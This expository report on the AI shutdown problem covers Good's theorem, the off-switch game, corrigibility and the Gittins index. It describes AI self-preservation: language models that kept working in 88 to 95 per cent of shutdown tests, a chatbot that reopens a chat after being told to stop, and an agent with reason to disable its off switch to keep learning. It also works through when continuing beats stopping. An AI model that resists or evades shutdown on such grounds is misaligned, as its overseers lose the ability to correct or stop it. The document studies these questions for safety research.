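# When the value of future learning makes shutdown costly to an uncertain agent

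## An uncertain agent that is told to stop

In research on artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that chooses its actions in pursuit of a goal, and a shutdown command is a human instruction to stop. The shutdown problem is how to build an agent that obeys this command, does not interfere with people's ability to give it, and otherwise does its job well. Many of the standard arguments concern agents that are sure of their goals. An agent that doubts whether its work does any good seems easier to stop, because it has a reason to listen to people who may know better, but it may also have a reason to continue, because continuing is often how it would find out.

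A medical clinic might use a software assistant to write the text messages that remind patients of their appointments. The assistant has drafted a blunter style of message. It estimates a 40 per cent chance that the new style would lead ten more patients a week to keep their appointments, and a 60 per cent chance that it would put patients off, so that ten fewer do. Sending the new messages for one week would show which is true. Before that week begins, the clinic's manager tells the assistant to stop and gives no reason. If the assistant stops, the clinic goes back to its old messages and the assistant never learns whether the new style helps.

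### Belief, evidence and expected utility

The 40 per cent is a degree of belief, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how confident the agent is that something is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes the standard account, which has two rules. First, degrees of belief are never negative, and they add up to 1 across any set of possibilities of which exactly one must be true. Second, the agent responds to evidence by conditionalization. It sets its belief in every possibility that the evidence rules out to zero, then scales up the rest by a common factor so that they add up to 1 again. Its new belief in A after learning E is p(A | E) = p(A and E) / p(E).

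Suppose the attendance figures are noisy. Attendance rises in three weeks out of four if the new style helps, and in one week out of four if it does harm. The assistant then starts with four possibilities: help with a rise (0.30), help with a fall (0.10), harm with a rise (0.15) and harm with a fall (0.45). If attendance rises, the assistant rules out the two possibilities with a fall and rescales the remaining 0.30 and 0.15 to about 0.67 and 0.33, so it now thinks the new style is twice as likely to help as to do harm. In the original case, where one week of attendance shows for certain whether the style helps, the same procedure moves the probability that it helps to 1 or 0.

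Neth (2025) points out in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that exact conditionalization is computationally intractable in general, so an AI agent could at best approximate it. The classic theorem on the value of learning, however, assumes an agent that is certain to conditionalize exactly.

To choose between acts, the agent needs utilities as well as beliefs. A utility is a number for how good an outcome is by the agent's own goal. An act's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and the usual advice is to take the act that has the highest expected utility. If each kept appointment counts as one unit and the old messages count as zero, a week of the new style has an expected utility of 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10 = −2, so stopping is better because its expected utility is zero.

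The sizes of the utilities matter here, not just their order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a walker who faces a 60 per cent chance of rain. If staying dry with free hands is worth 10, staying dry with an umbrella 5 and getting wet 0, then taking the umbrella has the higher expected utility, 5 against 4. If the values are instead 8, 4 and 2, their order is the same, but leaving the umbrella at home is now better, 4.4 against 4. For the clinic's assistant, likewise, the choice depends on how many appointments a bad week loses compared with how many a good one gains.

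### How far ahead the agent looks

The figure of −2 covers only one week. If the assistant expects to run for two weeks and can drop the new style after a bad first week, the trial is worth +2. The first week still loses 2 on average, but it shows the assistant which guess was right. In the second week, the assistant carries on with probability 0.4 and gains 10, or goes back to the old messages with probability 0.6 and gains nothing, which adds 4 on average. Stopping before the trial is then the worse choice by the assistant's own goal, even though its initial beliefs are the same as in the one-week case.

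That number is the horizon, the number of rounds the agent expects to act or cares about. *Reinforcement Learning*, by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, compares two common ways of handling it. With a finite horizon, the agent adds up the payoffs it expects over a fixed number of steps and ignores whatever comes later. With discounting, it looks ahead without limit but multiplies a payoff t steps away by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. At γ = 0.9, the 4 the assistant expects from the second week shrinks to 3.6, and the trial is worth 1.6. Receiving 10 a week for ever is worth 10 / (1 − 0.9) = 100.

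γ can be read as an interest rate or as "a probability of living another step". The second reading suits an agent that people may switch off. If each step is a week, a γ of 0.9 means a one-in-ten chance each week that the agent will not reach the next. Two agents with the same goal and the same evidence can therefore choose differently because they expect to last for different lengths of time. Kaelbling and colleagues give a small example with three options. Over five steps, the options yield total rewards of 6, 0 and 0, so the agent should take the first. With γ = 0.9 and no end date, their values are 16.2, 59.0 and 58.5, which makes the first option by far the worst.

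### Acting, deferring and complying

The agent acts if it sends the new messages without asking anyone. It defers if it shows the manager the draft, waits for a yes or a no, and abides by the answer. It complies if it stops once the manager has said stop. Discussions of shutdown often fail to distinguish these, and a result about one may not apply to another.

The best-known formal model, *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), is about deferring to a human. The robot in it has three options: take an action in a way that bypasses the human, for instance by disabling its off switch; announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off; or switch itself off. The paper proves that a robot unsure whether the action is good or bad does best to wait, provided the human chooses rationally. But the game ends when the human decides, so the robot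 never has to choose whether to obey.

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, add that later move to the model. Their agent decides twice, once before the human's request and once after it. Their example is a chatbot rewarded in training for the time a person spends in conversation. Before any request, it can shape the conversation so that the person does not want to leave. After a request, it can shut down, or it can open a new chat window and keep talking. Carey and Everitt call an agent obedient if it shuts down with certainty when the human asks. They judge this by supposing that the request happens, whatever the human would really have done, so an agent cannot qualify just by making sure that nobody ever asks.

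Designers want the agent to be corrigible, which involves more than stopping when told. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) applies the term to a system that cooperates when its creators try to correct it, despite the incentives a rational agent would have by default to resist. Such a system tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures, and preserves people's ability to correct it and any new agents it builds. The paper's formal requirements separate shutting down when someone presses the button from having no incentive to prevent the press. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) also makes this distinction. An assistant that obeyed every command but hid patients' complaints from the manager would meet the requirement about obeying but fail the one about prevention.

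Thorstad also gives an everyday example of compliance. A dog on a walk picks up something foul and drops it when its owner asks, though it would rather have eaten it if left alone. Similarly, an agent may prefer continuing to stopping when nobody has asked it to stop, and still stop when asked, if its preferences take the request into account. A high value on continuing therefore creates pressure against complying but does not by itself amount to disobedience.

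Thorstad describes a direct test of whether language models comply with shutdown. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would run a script that shut them down. The three most capable models in the set, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time, meaning that they managed to go on answering questions. An added instruction to comply reduced this to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. A team at DeepMind then found that the behaviour disappeared in three leading models once the instructions explained how to shut down. Thorstad concludes that the experiment is weak evidence of resistance in cases where both the request and the reasons for it are clear, which seems right. It is also no evidence about learning,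 because nothing in the task made a model uncertain about the worth of its work in a way that another problem would have resolved.

### Learning from the human and learning from results

The assistant in the clinic could learn from the manager or from the attendance figures. The manager may have read complaints that the assistant has not seen, in which case "stop" is evidence about the new style. Similarly, the robot in the off-switch game treats a press of the switch as evidence about what the human wants. A power cut from lightning would give it no such information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also showed that if the human presses at random, waiting is never better for the robot than the better of its other two moves. The robot has a reason to listen only because the human's decision depends on whether the action is good.

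An agent that expects no benefit from the human's decision has no such reason to defer. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, considers an agent that treats its goal as settled and sees no value in a human override, either as evidence about the goal or as a correction of its own errors. Under continued oversight, people might revoke that agent's goal, so it would gain, other things equal, from making an override less likely. By contrast, Clark finds that an agent uncertain of its objective prefers to defer, so long as its uncertainty is well calibrated and the human is rational enough.

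Attendance figures, by contrast, come in only if the messages go out, so the agent won't get them if it obeys a command to stop. The chance to learn from the results of acting gives the agent a reason to continue. That reason can outweigh its reasons to stop even when it thinks its activity is more likely to be bad than good, as in the two-week calculation.

In the game that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analyze, the human's use of the switch is the only source of information about the objective. They call this an important limitation near the end of their paper. If the robot had other sources, they write, it might have an incentive to disable its switch, learn what it can, and then decide whether the action is better than being off. According to the LessWrong article *updated deference*, an AI that foresees such learning already has a reason to avoid shutdown.

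So making an agent uncertain is not enough. Soares and colleagues warned of this in 2015, describing an agent that aims to maximise the inner satisfaction of all humans but does not know what produces it. Such an agent would want to find out whether opiates or stimulants work better. Its programmers might expect to correct it by telling it how unhappy they were, but it would still resist their attempts to turn it off and stop it drugging people. The agent learns from evidence about how to satisfy humans, but its programmers need it to question whether inner satisfaction is the right goal.

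### When is going on worth more than stopping?

The clinic's assistant has a reason to stop when told to and a reason to continue, and neither is always stronger. Which option has the higher expected utility depends on what the agent believes about its activity, how far ahead it looks, and what form the interruption takes. This comparison describes what such an agent would prefer, but it doesn't settle whether anyone should build an agent that acts on that preference, and the work on corrigibility suggests caution.

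Most of the ideas needed here are already published. They include theorems on the value of information (the expected gain from choosing after learning something instead of before), the off-switch game and its successors, and, for repeated trials, the Gittins index, which scores an uncertain option by combining its expected payoff with the value of what trying it would teach. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proves that no agent that simply maximises the discounted sum of a single reward can meet all five formal requirements of Soares and colleagues across a certain class of problems. In those problems, being off earns zero reward for ever, the agent has a way to tamper with its own reward, and some states that people regard as catastrophic still earn a positive reward. Because being off earns zero, any agent that expects a positive total from continuing will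 rank continuing above being off.

No published paper appears to apply the Gittins index to a shutdown command. That application is new to this report, as is the arithmetic for the clinic example and for the similar two-state example later on. The derivations use established theorems but are not themselves as well established, and they are short enough to check by hand.

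## Why deferring is best when there is only one decision

Suppose another clinic has already tried the blunter reminders for a week and offers to send its attendance figures. The assistant has not yet chosen between the old messages and the new ones, will choose only once, and can read the figures without giving anything up. Reading them first seems obviously sensible. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that, under certain assumptions, information obtained this way never lowers the expected utility of a decision. The argument that an uncertain robot should leave its off switch alone is Good's argument with a human's answer in place of the attendance figures.

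### Good's theorem

Let the other clinic's figures be as noisy as those in the earlier example, pointing the right way in three weeks out of four, and let the assistant start from the same 40 per cent. These are the weekly gains in appointments that it expects, compared with the old messages:

| | After a rise (probability 0.45) | After a fall (probability 0.55) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| New messages | +3.33 | −6.36 | −2 |
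| Old messages | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the assistant chooses without reading the figures, it can only compare the averages in the last column, so it keeps the old messages and gains nothing. If it reads the figures first, it can choose the better entry in the column that applies, using the new messages after a rise and the old ones after a fall. That policy has an expected gain of 0.45 × 3.33 + 0.55 × 0 = 1.5 appointments, so this is what the figures are worth to the assistant before it knows what they show.

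In general, an agent has a set of acts to choose from and can learn which one of several mutually exclusive results has occurred. Write EU(f) for the expected utility of act f by the agent's present beliefs, and EU(f | E) for its expected utility once the agent has conditionalized on result E. Good's theorem is then

Σ p(E) × max EU(f | E) ≥ max EU(f),

where the sum runs over the possible results and each maximum runs over the acts. The left side is the value of learning first, and the right side is the value of choosing now.

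The present expected utility of any act f is the average of its expected utilities after each result, so EU(f) = Σ p(E) × EU(f | E). After each result, the best act is at least as good as f, so replacing f's value with the best act's value cannot lower any term in the sum. The expected utility of waiting for the result and then choosing the best act is therefore at least as large as EU(f) for every act f, including the one that looks best now. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, summarize this by saying that the average of the maximums is at least as high as the maximum average. The two are equal only when some single act is best, or ties for best, whatever the result.

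Under the theorem, the assistant cannot expect to lose by looking, but it can still be unlucky. There is a 15 per cent chance that attendance at the other clinic rose even though the new style does harm, and in that case the assistant would have done better not to look.

Before Good, Frank Ramsey sketched a version of the theorem in two manuscript pages from the 1920s, which Skyrms describes in *The Value of Knowledge*. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds another forerunner in an article Hosiasson published in 1931. The difference between the two sides of the inequality is the value of information. Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, cites work by David Blackwell (1951) and Ronald Howard (1966), among others, for that definition.

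### What the proof assumes

Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the conclusion "clearly false" when nobody states its assumptions. There are four, and each matters for shutdown.

Good's theorem applies only when learning is free, meaning that it takes no time or money the agent could have used elsewhere and doesn't change what the outcomes are worth. Bradley and Steele point out that learning from a friend how your novel ends isn't free in this sense, because knowing the ending spoils the book. The assistant's trial of the new messages isn't free either, because its first week loses appointments on average. The theorem alone therefore never shows that an agent should keep acting in order to learn.

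The agent must also have the same options after learning as before. Skyrms illustrates this with a scene from an Abbott and Costello film, in which Costello has to keep a match dry until it is needed. He lights it early to check that it is dry, so he can no longer use it when the time comes.

The third assumption is that the agent maximizes expected utility without treating its own choice as evidence about the world. Some philosophers instead defend evidential decision theory, which rates an act by how good the news would be that one had performed it. Skyrms uses a variant of Newcomb's problem to show that Good's theorem fails under this theory. You can take an opaque box alone, or take it together with a transparent box that holds a thousand dollars. A psychologist has already put a million dollars in the opaque box if her test predicted that you would take it alone, and nothing if it predicted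 that you would take both. She now offers you a free look inside the opaque box. You know that after looking you would take both boxes whatever you saw, and taking both is evidence that the opaque box is empty. So an evidential decision theorist turns down the look.

Last, the agent must be certain that it will conditionalize on what it learns and then choose the act that is best by its new beliefs. Actually doing so is not enough. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who has good reason to avoid observations because he firmly believes that his captor is about to put a worm in his brain that will make him update on the opposite of whatever he observes.

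The result doesn't require the agent to learn anything for certain. Graves, in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extends it to agents whose experience only makes some proposition more or less probable, provided that they revise their other beliefs by a rule due to Richard Jeffrey.

### The off-switch game and the hotel

In the off-switch game, the human knows what the proposed action is worth to her, and the robot does not. Call that worth U. The robot's aim is to do well by the human, so its payoff is the same as hers:

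| The robot's move | If the human would stop the action | If the human would allow it |
|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | U | U |
| Propose the action and wait | 0 | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

A rational human allows the action when U is zero or more and stops it when U is negative. A robot that waits therefore gets U when U is positive and 0 otherwise, which is always the better of the two available payoffs. So waiting is never worse than acting or switching off, and it is strictly better than both if the robot thinks the action might be good and might be bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state this as Theorem 1 and call the reasoning "exactly analogous" to the theorem on the value of information.

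The robot's incentive to wait, Δ, is the value of waiting minus the value of its best alternative. If the human is rational, Δ is the smaller of two amounts. The first is the probability that the action is good times its average value when good, which the robot would give up by switching itself off. The second is the probability that the action is bad times its average harm when bad, which the robot would risk by acting without asking.

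Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the off-switch paper, later gave an example that Neth reproduces. Rob is an AI assistant who can book Alice into an expensive hotel. Rob does not know how much she would like it, and considers every value from −40 to 60 equally likely. Booking has an expected utility of 10, the midpoint of that range, so Rob would book if it could not ask. If it asks, there is a 60 per cent chance that Alice says yes, in which case the hotel is worth 30 to her on average. In the other 40 per cent of cases she says no and nothing happens. Asking therefore has an expected utility of 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18. This is 8 more than booking without asking, because Alice's veto removes a 40 per cent chance of a stay that would be worth −20 on average.

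This gain shrinks as Rob becomes more confident. Neth moves Rob's range up to between −10 and 90, so that Rob is 90 per cent sure that Alice would want the hotel. Booking is now worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5, so Rob should still ask unless the question would annoy Alice by more than half a unit. Once Rob is certain, the gain is zero, and asking a rational Alice is only as good as Rob's best move.

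### When the human makes mistakes

Theorem 1 assumes that the human never gets the answer wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car should not show the child a big red off switch, because it has little doubt about what it ought to do and the toddler is a poor judge of whether it is doing it.

Their Theorem 2 makes the trade-off exact for a robot whose belief about U follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and variance σ². Let π(U) be the probability that the human allows an action worth U, and let π′ be the slope of that function. Then

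Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C).

C is the event that the human corrects the robot by overruling the choice it would have made alone. If μ is positive, the robot would have acted, so the human corrects it by vetoing the action. If μ is negative, the robot would have switched itself off, so the human corrects it by permitting the action.

The formula follows from a standard fact about normal distributions: E[Uπ(U)] = μE[π] + σ²E[π′]. The left side is the value of waiting. When μ is positive, the robot's best alternative is to act, which is worth μ. Subtracting μ from the value of waiting leaves σ²E[π′] − μ(1 − E[π]), where 1 − E[π] is the probability of a veto. When μ is negative, the best alternative is worth 0, so the difference is σ²E[π′] − |μ|E[π], where E[π] is the probability of permission.

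The subtracted term, |μ| Pr(C), is what the robot would expect to lose if corrections were unrelated to how good the action was. A robot that expects the action to be worth 10 and faces a 40 per cent chance of a random veto expects to lose 4. The other term, σ² E[π′], is how much the human's judgement is worth. The average slope E[π′] measures how much more likely she is to allow an action as its value rises, and it is zero if she decides by flipping a coin. The slope is multiplied by σ² because her judgement matters more when the robot is more uncertain about the action's value.

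Some numbers show how the terms interact. Let the human perceive the action's worth with a random error, also normally distributed, and allow the action if what she perceives is positive. The robot's uncertainty is the same in all four rows, with a standard deviation σ of 30:

| Expected worth of the action (μ) | Standard deviation of the human's error | Worth of her judgement | Cost of random corrections | Δ |
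|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 11.3 | 3.7 | 7.6 |
| 10 | 40 | 7.0 | 4.2 | 2.8 |
| 40 | 0 | 4.9 | 3.6 | 1.3 |
| 40 | 40 | 5.2 | 8.5 | −3.3 |

The robot does best to wait in the first three rows and to act without asking in the last. Acting without asking is best here only when the human makes errors and the robot also has a higher opinion of its plan.

Making a robot as uncertain as possible can make it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot that receives a noisy signal of what the human wants and treats the signal as noisier than it really is. This increased the robot's incentive to wait, but beyond a certain point the robot did less good for the human. It did the most good when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and excess doubt reduced this benefit more when the robot had more actions to choose from. The researchers conclude that an overconfident agent will be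 hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective.

Normal distributions are convenient but often unrealistic. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) shows that, whatever the shape of the robot's beliefs, its best move depends on only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average worth if good, its average worth if bad, and the probability that the human decides correctly in each case. Acting beats waiting when the gains that wrong vetoes would block outweigh the harms that right vetoes would prevent. If Alice gives the wrong answer with probability e whether or not she would like the hotel, asking is worth 18 × (1 − e) − 8 × e, or 18 − 26e. Acting is worth 18 − 8 = 10, so Rob should ask as long as e is below about 31 per cent.

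In both of these models, the robot starts with its beliefs about the human. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), it forms them from a message she sends. The message consists of choices, such as which of two risottos she prefers, and the robot uses it to estimate her utilities before it acts, does nothing or defers. If the human is prone to error, the robot defers only if it is uncertain about her utilities, although uncertainty alone is not enough. If sending messages also reduces her payoff, a robot with no uncertainty never defers, even to a human who makes no errors. In 1,000 simulated cases, robots that kept only a single best estimate of the human's utilities never deferred, while those that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did. Approximate methods of tracking uncertainty led to much the same decisions as the most exact method.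 Benavoli and colleagues conclude that designers should not build such systems on models that give no measure of uncertainty.

### Agents that would rather not know

In the off-switch result, deferring is attractive because it lets the agent learn. Neth objects that some agents, including some that people might have good reason to build, do not always want to learn. Neth argues that this can be because of their attitudes to risk, because their beliefs are too vague for exact probabilities, or because they doubt their own updating.

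The best-known theory of the first kind is the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, in which an outcome's weight depends on both its probability and its rank among the possible outcomes. The calculation starts with the utility of the worst outcome, then adds the gain in utility from each outcome to the next better one, multiplied by r(x), where x is the probability of getting at least that better outcome. If r(x) = x, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(x) = x², a gain with a 50 per cent chance is multiplied by only 25 per cent, so the worst case matters more than it does in ordinary expected utility.

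In *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019) describe a case in which such an agent refuses free evidence. The agent holds one of a hundred numbered tickets, and its utility equals the dollars it receives. The safe option pays $1,000 whatever the ticket. The risky option pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,000 on tickets 2 to 11 and $1,000 on the rest. With r(x) = x², the risky option is worth 0.99² × 1,000 + 0.10² × 1,000 = 990.1, so the agent prefers the safe one. Before choosing, the agent can find out whether its ticket is among the first eleven. If it is, the risky option is worth (10/11)² × 2,000, or about 1,653, and the agent switches to it. If not, the two options pay the same. Learning first therefore gives the same payoffs as taking the risky option, which the agent currently likes less, so it would rather not know. An expected-utility maximizer values the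 risky option at 1,090 and takes it with or without the information.

Subtracting 1,000 from every payoff turns this into an off-switch problem. Being off is worth 0, and the action loses 1,000 on ticket 1, gains 1,000 on the next ten and changes nothing on the others. Suppose the human knows only whether the ticket is among the first eleven, and allows any action whose expected utility is not negative. She will always say yes. The robot values asking her at −9.9 and being off at 0, so its dislike of risk leads it to switch itself off instead of deferring. In general, a veto can only replace a gain or a loss with zero, so asking narrows the spread of payoffs compared with acting. An agent with r(x) = x² dislikes spread, so it will never prefer acting to asking where an expected-utility maximizer with the same beliefs would prefer to ask.

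Vague beliefs can also lead an agent to pay to avoid free evidence. In an example from Bradley and Steele, two urns hold ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but you have no idea how the colours are divided between the urns. Someone tosses a coin to choose an urn and draws a marble from it. You can bet on black, winning 3 if you are right and losing 1 if you are wrong. Before you know which urn the coin picked, the chance of black is one half and the bet is worth 1. Once you know, the chance of black could be anything from 0 to 1, and the bet could be worth anything from −1 to 3. If you choose the option with the best worst case, you would then decline the bet and get 0. Foreseeing this, you would pay any price below 1 not to learn which urn it was. Bradley and Steele prefer a more permissive rule, which excludes an option only when another is better by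 every probability you take seriously. They prove that an agent following this rule is sometimes allowed to pay to avoid free evidence but never has to.

The third ground is the hardest to avoid by design, because it arises even for agents that maximize ordinary expected utility with exact probabilities. An agent that always conditionalizes perfectly may still reasonably be uncertain that it always will. Neth gives the example of Ann, who can bet on the second toss of a coin of unknown bias and may see the first toss before she decides. Whichever way the first toss lands, she should then give a repeat a probability of 2/3. She can decline to bet, place a small bet that wins or loses 1, or place a large one that wins 2 or loses 10. Without seeing the first toss, the best she can expect is 0. If she sees it and updates correctly, the small bet on a repeat is worth 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. But Ann suspects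 that she may read too much into one toss. If she became more than 90 per cent sure of a repeat, she would place the large bet, which by her current probabilities is worth 2 × 2/3 − 10 × 1/3 = −2.

Let ε be the probability Ann gives to overreacting in this way. Looking at the first toss is then worth (1 − ε)/3 − 2ε, which is negative when ε is greater than 1/7. So Ann should look if she puts ε at 10 per cent, but not if she puts it at 20 per cent. Neth thinks people avoid information for this reason in ordinary life, for example when teachers mark essays without seeing the students' names.

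Neth also proves two general results about agents whose updating errors have no systematic connection with which act is best. If such an agent has any doubt that it will conditionalize, however small, there is some possible choice in which it would rather not have free information. Such doubt also never makes information more valuable. The first result doesn't show that the agent will often face such a choice, and Ann's doubt had to be fairly large before she did better by not looking.

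All these agents avoid evidence because they foresee that it would lead them to a choice they now think is worse. Campbell-Moore and Salow note that an agent doesn't have this problem if it can choose a plan in advance and stick to it. This is somewhat useful to a designer, because deferring, in the sense of abiding by the answer, is such a plan.

It also limits what the objection proves about the original game. Alice knows exactly what the hotel is worth to her, and her answer takes effect, so asking gives Rob the better payoff whatever the hotel is worth. Rob therefore loses nothing by asking, even if it weights risk or works with a range of probabilities. Doubts about its own updating don't matter either, because Rob doesn't need to update. Aversion to information becomes a reason not to ask when the human's own knowledge is incomplete, or when the robot hears the answer and then decides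 for itself. Neth accepts in a footnote that much depends on whether the answer takes effect automatically. Neth's separate argument about misleading answers applies even to agents that value information as Good's theorem requires.

### Less reason to ask, and less reason to stay

An aversion to information weakens an agent's reason to consult people before shutdown, but it also weakens the agent's reason to keep running in order to learn. The two-week trial of the new messages was worth +2 to the clinic's assistant, with a loss of 2 in the first week and a gain of 4 in the second. Suppose the assistant now assigns probability ε to reading the first week's results the wrong way round, and so dropping a good style or continuing with a bad one. The second week is then worth 0.4 × (1 − ε) × 10 − 0.6 × ε × 10, or 4 − 10ε, and the whole trial is worth 2 − 10ε. If ε is above 0.2, the trial has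 negative value, and the assistant does better by its own goal if it stops at once.

An assistant with only one week to run could instead ask a manager who knows whether the new style helps. If the assistant has no doubt about its reading of the answer, asking is worth 4 to it. With the same doubt as before, asking is worth 4 − 10ε, which is positive as long as ε is below 0.4. At ε = 0.3, the assistant would still ask but would no longer carry on to learn. If the manager's answer takes effect without the assistant having to interpret it, the doubt does not reduce the value of asking.

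Risk aversion has a similar effect. An assistant that uses r(x) = x² starts from the trial's worst result, a loss of 10 appointments, and adds 0.4² times the 30-appointment difference between that and the best result, a gain of 20. That makes the trial worth −5.2. Asking the manager is worth 0.4² × 10 = 1.6, because the worst that can happen is that she says no. In this example, risk aversion removes the reason to stay on before it removes the reason to ask, because a trial, unlike a well-informed answer, can do harm while the assistant learns from it. An agent that values information less than Good's theorem requires is therefore not always harder to switch off.

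All of this assumes that an AI system follows some decision rule. Neth grants this for the sake of argument but warns that nothing in the transformer, the neural-network design behind current language models, obviously corresponds to one. There is also a wider worry about safety proofs in general. Strong assumptions, such as that the agent is certain it will update by conditionalizing and has perfect access to what people want, allow a proof that it will always defer, but real systems may not satisfy them. Weaker assumptions apply to more systems, but much less can be proved from them.

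## The Gittins index and the decision to keep trying

Good's theorem does not cover the clinic's assistant when it decides again every week and learning means losing appointments. Each choice affects both what the assistant gains now and what it will know later. Statisticians call this kind of repeated choice a bandit problem, after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit". A gambler faces several machines with unknown payout rates and can learn about a machine only by playing it. In *Multi-armed Bandits and the Gittins Index Theorem*, Weber quotes the mathematician Peter Whittle, who saw these problems as examples of a conflict present in all human action, "information versus immediate payoff".

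The usual motivating example is medical. Villar, Bowden and Wason (2015), in *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials*, trace the mathematics to a 1933 paper and point out a conflict between its two aims, finding the best treatment and giving it to patients. To compare treatments, doctors have to give each one to somebody, so some patients get a worse one.

### One uncertain treatment and one known one

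The simplest bandit problem has one uncertain option and one with a known payoff. Suppose a doctor treats one patient per round. The old treatment works for 60 per cent of patients. The new one has an unknown success rate, and the doctor considers every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely (a uniform prior). A success counts as 1, a failure as 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

With a uniform prior, the chance that the new treatment works on the next patient is (s + 1) / (s + f + 2) after s successes and f failures. It starts at 1/2, then rises to 2/3 if the first patient recovers or falls to 1/3 if not. The weights on the rounds (1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on) add up to 10, so using the old treatment forever is worth 6 and using the new one forever is worth 5.

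The doctor can do better than either by trying the new treatment once, keeping it if it works and going back to the old one if it fails. The first round is worth 0.5. The later rounds have a total weight of 9, and the doctor expects 2/3 per round after a success and 0.6 per round after a failure. The plan is worth 0.5 + ½ × 9 × 2/3 + ½ × 9 × 0.6 = 6.2. So the new treatment is worth trying, even though it is worse on present evidence.

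Hirling, Nicoletti and Celani (2025), in *Information-directed sampling for bandits*, computed the best policy for a gambler choosing between two coins whose odds both depend on one hidden fact. The first coin wins either 70 or 30 per cent of the time, and the second either 45 or 55 per cent. Tossing the first coin gives more information, because its two possible rates are further apart. Over a range of beliefs about the hidden fact, the best policy is to toss the first coin even though the gambler thinks the second is more likely to win.

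### The best rate an option can offer

If the old treatment worked for 90 per cent of patients, trying the new one would presumably not be worthwhile. At some rate between 60 and 90 per cent, the doctor should be indifferent between the two treatments, and that rate is the new treatment's Gittins index. John Gittins and D. M. Jones presented the idea at a meeting of statisticians in Budapest in 1972 and published it in 1974. Gittins developed it further in 1979 under the name "dynamic allocation index". Few people had expected the bandit problem to be solved. In *The Gittins Index*, Scully and Terenin (2025) retell Whittle's story of a colleague who asked an eminent researcher what he would say if told that someone had solved it, and the researcher replied that the problem "is not of such a nature that it can be solved".

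The definition uses the notion of a stopping rule, which tells the agent when to quit an option on the basis of what it has seen so far. Weber illustrates the restriction with a rhyme about toast, which advises waiting until the bread smokes and taking it out seven seconds earlier. Nobody can follow that advice, because it depends on something that has not happened yet. Write r_t for the payoff in round t, starting at t = 0, and τ for the round in which the agent quits, having tried the option at least once. The index is

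G = max over stopping rules of E[Σ γ^t r_t] / E[Σ γ^t],

where both sums run over the rounds before τ. The numerator is the discounted reward that the agent expects to collect before quitting. The denominator is the discounted time it expects to spend collecting it. The index is therefore the highest average rate of reward that the option can offer to an agent who chooses well when to quit.

For the new treatment at γ = 0.9, simple stopping rules already get close to the answer:

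| When the doctor quits the new treatment | Expected reward | Expected time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one patient, whatever happens | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.500 |
| Never | 5.00 | 10.00 | 0.500 |
| If the first patient fails to recover; otherwise never | 3.50 | 5.50 | 0.636 |
| At the first failure, whenever it comes | 1.73 | 2.56 | 0.677 |
| If either of the first two patients fails to recover; otherwise never | 2.83 | 4.15 | 0.681 |

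In the third row, the doctor always spends one round on the new treatment and has an even chance of spending the other 9 units of discounted time on it, which gives 1 + 4.5 = 5.5. The reward is 0.5 + 4.5 × 2/3 = 3.5. The first two rules get no more than the average of 0.5 because the doctor's decision to quit or stay doesn't depend on how the patients do. The other three rules do better because the doctor is more likely to stay when the treatment is good.

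Weber's table of indices gives 0.7029 for the best rule. An agent following that rule quits as soon as the option's index, recalculated after each result, falls below its starting value. With Weber's numbers, the doctor would quit after a failure on the first or second patient. If the first two treatments succeeded, the doctor would tolerate one later failure, but would tolerate a second only if the treatment had succeeded five times.

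### Retirement and the sure payoff

The index has another definition that seems different. Suppose the agent can switch at any time to a sure payoff of λ per round and keep it for ever. Weber points out that an agent who switches has no reason to switch back, since it learns nothing new about the uncertain option after leaving it. The agent therefore only has to decide when to switch.

Switching at once is worth λ / (1 − γ). Suppose a stopping rule has expected discounted reward R and expected discounted time T. An agent that tries the option and switches by this rule gets R from the option and λ per step afterwards, which comes to R + λ × (1 / (1 − γ) − T). Subtracting the value of switching at once leaves R − λT, which is positive exactly when R / T is greater than λ. So trying the option is worthwhile if some stopping rule has a ratio above λ, and the agent is indifferent when λ equals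 the highest ratio, which is the Gittins index.

Whittle used this comparison to prove theorems. In his version, the agent may retire by permanently giving up the option in return for a single payment M. Heckman (2021), in *Gittins Index, Pandora's Box, and Miller's Model of Learning and Labor Market*, draws on Whittle's 1982 textbook to explain the index. The agent is indifferent when M equals G / (1 − γ), the value of receiving a sure G every round for ever. With an index of 0.7029 and γ = 0.9, this is about 7.03. Retirement is also a natural model of shutdown, since an agent that is off gets a fixed value and learns nothing more.

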